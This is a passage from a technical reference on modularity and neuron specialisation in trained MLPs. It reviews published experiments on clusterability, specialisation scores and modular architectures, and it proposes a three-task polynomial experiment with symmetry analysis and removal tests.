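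"Almost always" has a precise meaning here that matters for synthetic tasks. At each training point, list the change in slope of every output as a vector. The solution is not unique if the vectors at two neighbouring interior points are both non-zero and point in the same direction. Random data practically never meet this condition, but a formula can. For the outputs $x$ and $x^2$, the slope of $x$ never changes, so every vector has the form $(0,c)$ with $c>0$ and many solutions are equally good. For $x^2$ and $x^3$, the second change in slope divided by the first is

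$$x_{i-1}+x_i+x_{i+1},$$

which is different at every point, so the solution is unique.

Given the theorem, the penalty alone can explain why every neuron in such a network contributes to every output, so this sharing is weaker evidence that the outputs have related formulas. The theorem covers only networks with the smallest possible penalty, which training may not reach. Nakhleh and colleagues also give evidence of a similar effect with several inputs and many outputs, but that result is approximate.

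Sharing neurons between outputs doesn't reduce the L2 penalty when the outputs' slopes change in different places. In a separable task, the slope of $y_1$ changes with $x_1$ and the slope of $y_2$ changes with $x_2$, so a neuron that helps fit one output doesn't help fit the other. The 512 polynomials are closer to the case in the theorem because they all depend on the same two numbers. For networks trained on them, an L2 penalty probably favors sharing neurons largely regardless of which monomials the outputs have in common.

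### Mixtures of two kinds of picture

A task can also require different processing for different examples, as the mixture of handwritten digits and vertical lines does. Filan and colleagues built two versions of that mixture. In one, every class contained both kinds of picture. In the other, classes 0 to 4 contained only lines and classes 5 to 9 only digits. The table gives the average n-cuts after pruning.

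| Training data | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Digits alone | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| Lines alone | 7.36 | 6.85 |
| Both kinds in every class | 7.96 | 6.93 |
| Separate classes for each kind | 8.26 | 7.78 |

The version with separate classes seems to give a network more opportunity to separate the two kinds of processing, yet its n-cuts were higher than those of the other mixture. This is only weak evidence against the idea that different regions handle different kinds of picture, because the comparison uses raw n-cuts without the scores of shuffled copies. The networks trained on lines with dropout also generalised badly, with 91% accuracy on the training pictures and 30% on new ones. Filan and colleagues question how widely the results apply, both because of this problem and because the pictures of lines are artificial.

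### A different relevant input in each cluster

Regression makes this kind of question easier to study, because the researcher knows exactly what the network should do with each example. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, drew examples from 25 clusters and gave the network 60 inputs. In cluster $c$, input $c$ is close to 1 and the rest of the first 25 inputs are close to 0, which marks the cluster. The target depends on one of the next 25 inputs, $t=x_{25+c}$, through one of these functions:

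$$\frac{t^2-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad \frac{t^3-3t}{\sqrt6},\qquad \sin t,\qquad \tanh t.$$

The two polynomials are Hermite polynomials, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 when $t$ is standard normal. The last ten inputs are irrelevant.

The network is an ordinary MLP with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, and it receives no cluster labels beyond the marks in the inputs. To solve the task, it has to use $t$ when the mark is present and ignore it otherwise. A single ReLU neuron can do this. If $r$ is the marker input for its cluster, the neuron could compute

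$$\text{ReLU}(t+4r-4).$$

Inside the cluster, $r$ is about 1 and the neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(t)$. In other clusters, $r$ is about 0 and the neuron outputs 0 unless $t$ exceeds 4, which happens about once in 30,000 examples.

Abedsoltan and colleagues look for such neurons with a specialisation score. For neuron $j$ with incoming weights $w_j$, it is

$$S_j=\max_c\frac{\sqrt{w_{j,c}^2+w_{j,25+c}^2}}{\lVert w_j\rVert}.$$

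A score of 1 means all of the neuron's incoming weight comes from one cluster's marker and the input relevant to that cluster. A neuron counts as specialised if it scores at least 0.9. A second measure is the share of the neuron's mean squared activity that comes from examples in its own cluster.

The experiments tested four nonlinearities, ReLU, GELU, ReGLU and SwiGLU. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, while ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons compute two weighted sums and use one to control how much of the other passes through. The percentages of specialised neurons are based only on active neurons, which together account for 99.9% of the total importance, measured by the sizes of their weights.

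| Nonlinearity | Active neurons | Specialised | Average activity from own cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 65% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 44% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44% | 95% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58% | 67% |

In the ReLU network, about 610 neurons, or 24 per cluster, reached the threshold for specialisation, though most active neurons did not. No neurons reached it when the researchers randomised the directions of the weights but kept the total weight on the markers and on the relevant inputs the same. A neuron equally active in every cluster would get 4% of its activity from each.

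Neurons also specialise when each cluster has more than one relevant input. In another experiment with 50 clusters, the target depended on a different random weighted sum of 20 inputs in each cluster. About 22% of the active ReLU neurons were specialised, and on average 97% of their activity came from their own cluster. When the target depended on three weighted sums per cluster, the figures were 24% and 98%.

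A theorem in the same paper suggests why specialisation occurs. It assumes that the weights start very small, the clusters have a simple symmetric layout and every cluster uses the cubic Hermite polynomial. Early in training, each neuron almost surely turns towards the marker and the relevant input of a single cluster. Specialisation therefore doesn't require the formula to differ between clusters, as long as different inputs matter in each. The theorem needs no penalty on weights or connections, which distinguishes it from explanations of modules that rely on noise or sparsity.

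This is the clearest evidence that a feature of a regression task can produce specialised parts in an ordinary MLP. But the scores describe weights and activity, so they don't show that predictions for the other clusters would stay intact if one cluster's neurons were removed. That would be simple to test. Another useful control would be to use the sum of all 25 functions as the target for every example. Neurons might specialise in single inputs there too, even though the network would never need to switch between inputs.

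With one or two clusters, MLPs were about as accurate as a method that learns one set of relevant directions for the whole input space. With more clusters, the MLPs were more accurate. These comparisons don't measure the structure learned. The published specialisation scores come from tasks with 25 and 50 clusters that also differ in other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of clusters on structure.

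### More rules to choose between

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, did vary the number of functions that a network has to learn. In their MLP task, a code $c$ selects one of $R$ rules, and the target is

$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal. They used between 2 and 32 rules. They compared an ordinary network with modular architectures that have one built-in module per rule and roughly the same total number of parameters. A modular network's prediction is a weighted sum of its modules' outputs. Two versions had to learn the weighting, while an oracle version always used the correct module for the rule.

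Across about 20,000 networks, including recurrent and attention-based versions trained on suitable rules of their own, the oracle usually performed best, and its advantage was largest with many rules. Networks that had to learn which module to use beat ordinary ones only slightly. As the number of rules grew, they also divided the work less well, with some modules covering several rules and others hardly contributing. Mittal and colleagues call this collapse. One of their measures is

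$$1-R\min_m p(m),$$

where $p(m)$ is the average share of the weighting that module $m$ receives. It is 0 when four modules each get 25%, and 1 when one of them gets nothing.

This measure requires built-in modules, so it can't be applied to an ordinary MLP. The experiments therefore relate the number of rules to specialisation only in modular architectures, and report only accuracy for ordinary MLPs.

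One part per rule may also be the wrong structure to look for. A network could use the code to look up $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$, then multiply them by $x_1$ and $x_2$. This takes two multiplications whether there are 2 rules or 32. An ordinary MLP that worked this way would have two clear parts but fail any test for 32 parts.

### More inputs, and knowledge built into the network

The number of inputs affects how much data a network needs. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, trained ordinary ReLU networks on sums of sine waves:

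$$y(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau}a_{ij}\sin(\omega_{ij}u_i^\top x+\phi_{ij}).$$

The input $x$ has $m$ dimensions, and each of the $k$ pieces depends on a single weighted sum of them, $u_i^\top x$. Boopathy and colleagues varied $k$, $m$, the size of the network and the number of training examples. The errors broadly matched the predictions of a simplified theory that treats a network as a linear function of its parameters, although with little data the test error was higher than the theory predicted. According to the theory, the number of examples needed for a given error grows exponentially with $m$.

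The same theory predicts that a network with suitable built-in modules can avoid this growth. If each module receives only a few weighted sums of the inputs, the amount of data needed depends on how many sums it receives instead of on $m$. Each module still has to find the right sums, so the researchers developed a training rule to help with this.

These experiments measured error in the ordinary networks, not whether each of the $k$ pieces had its own neurons. The evidence about structure comes from Qian and colleagues' separable tasks, where networks needed many more examples to form separate channels when there were more inputs.

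In *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025) varied how much of a task's structure they built into the network, from fully connected networks to hierarchies with reusable modules. Reusing modules made learning more efficient and improved generalisation, especially with little data. This suggests that having the right modules helps, but it doesn't show whether a fully connected network would form them.

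### A proposed comparison of three tasks

None of these studies changes the structure of a polynomial task while holding its degree and scale fixed. The design below, proposed for this reference, would do so, but it has no published results.

Every network receives four independent standard normal inputs and has two outputs.

| Task | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | $x_1x_2$ | $x_3x_4$ |
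| Shared input | $x_1x_2$ | $x_2x_3$ |
| Mixed outputs | $(x_1x_2+x_3x_4)/\sqrt2$ | $(x_1x_2-x_3x_4)/\sqrt2$ |

All six outputs have degree 2 and a mean of zero. The variance of a product such as $x_1x_2$ is $E[x_1^2]\,E[x_2^2]=1$. In the mixed task, each output has a variance of $\tfrac12(1+1)=1$. The two outputs are uncorrelated in every task:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Separate:}\quad & E[x_1x_2x_3x_4]=0,\\
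\text{Shared input:}\quad & E[x_1x_2^2x_3]=E[x_1]\,E[x_2^2]\,E[x_3]=0,\\
\text{Mixed outputs:}\quad & \tfrac12\left(E[x_1^2x_2^2]-E[x_3^2x_4^2]\right)=0.
\end{aligned}$$

A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of 1 on every output, whereas in the 512-polynomial task the higher-degree monomials dominate the error. Each output also has a leap of 2 under Abbe and colleagues' definition for normally distributed inputs.

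The tasks also differ in unintended ways. The shared-input task doesn't use $x_4$, and its outputs tend to be large together because both contain $x_2$. The mixed outputs have fewer extreme values, with an average fourth power of 6 instead of 9. Training some shared-input networks without $x_4$ would show whether the unused input matters.

The main measurement would be a removal test, in which a researcher finds a part of the network and replaces its contribution with the average of that contribution. The table gives the mean squared error that each hypothesis predicts for the two outputs after this replacement, if the parts are perfectly clean.

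| Hypothesis | Separate | Shared input | Mixed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part per output | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| One part per product | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| One part per group of interacting inputs | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The shared-input task tests whether the network's parts correspond to products or to groups of inputs, because $x_2$ links all three relevant inputs into one group. The mixed task tests whether the parts correspond to products or to outputs. Equal errors of 0.5 on the two outputs could also come from diffuse damage, but adding and subtracting the outputs and dividing by $\sqrt2$ recovers the products. If the network has one part per product, the errors on the recovered products will be 1 and 0.

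If clusterability is only a by-product of learning, the removal tests may show none of these patterns. In that case, the trained networks' n-cuts should be lower than those of their shuffled copies by about the same margin in all three tasks.

### What symmetry settles in advance

The choice of training method matters more than it might seem, because some methods can't distinguish the separate task from the mixed one. The mixed outputs are $Ry$, where $y$ contains the separate outputs and

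$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix preserves lengths. Take a network for the separate task with output weights $W$ and error $e$. Changing its output weights to $RW$ gives an error of $Re$ on the mixed task, which has the same size. The error signal that reaches the hidden layers is also the same, since

$$(RW)^\top Re=W^\top R^\top Re=W^\top e.$$

Ordinary gradient descent therefore keeps the hidden layers of the two networks identical throughout training. If the output weights start as independent normal draws of equal variance and the output biases start at zero, $RW$ is as likely a starting point as $W$, so the two tasks produce the same distribution of hidden layers. This also holds with an L2 penalty or with noise in the hidden neurons, but not with an L1 penalty, pruning or Adam, which treat each weight separately.

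The shared-input task has a symmetry of its own. Its outputs are $x_2$ times the pair $(x_1,x_3)$, so rotating that pair rotates the outputs by the same angle. Provided that the first-layer weights also start as normal draws of equal variance, ordinary gradient descent has no reason to prefer parts for $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_3$ over parts for

$$\frac{x_2(x_1+x_3)}{\sqrt2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{x_2(x_3-x_1)}{\sqrt2}.$$

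A researcher who tested only for the designer's two products could miss a perfectly good separation into these rotated ones.

Because of these symmetries, the experiment needs two sets of runs. In the first, which uses ordinary gradient descent, the hidden layers for the separate and mixed tasks should score the same on average, so a consistent difference would suggest a mistake in the experiment. Ordinary gradient descent can't produce one group of hidden neurons per output in both tasks. Testing the hypothesis of one part per output therefore requires a second set of runs with L1 or pruning, which can favour the designer's outputs and products over their mixtures.

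### Measures and controls

The n-cut should use only the hidden layers, because the output weights differ between the separate and mixed tasks by design. It should be run with several numbers of groups and on shuffled copies of each network as well. The removal tests should cover groups of neurons as well as fitted subspaces, and should use separate examples to find the parts and to measure the damage. The subspace tests should use the earlier hidden layers, where success isn't guaranteed, rather than the last one.

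Drawing fresh examples at every training step would give channels that need many examples enough data to form. Test error and the strength of any sparsity penalty can both affect structure, so the researcher should compare networks with similar test errors and keep the penalty strength fixed across tasks. Untrained networks and random groups of the same size would be baselines for the removal tests.

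To distinguish functional parts from input wiring, a researcher could also apply a fixed random rotation to the four inputs before they enter the network, while computing the targets from the original inputs. Normally distributed inputs have the same distribution after a rotation, so ordinary gradient descent should learn equally well and form the same kinds of functional parts. Each part would draw on all four inputs, so measures that rely on separate input connections should show less structure. With L1 or pruning, the rotation could also change the functional parts, because keeping the products separate would no longer reduce the number of input connections as much.
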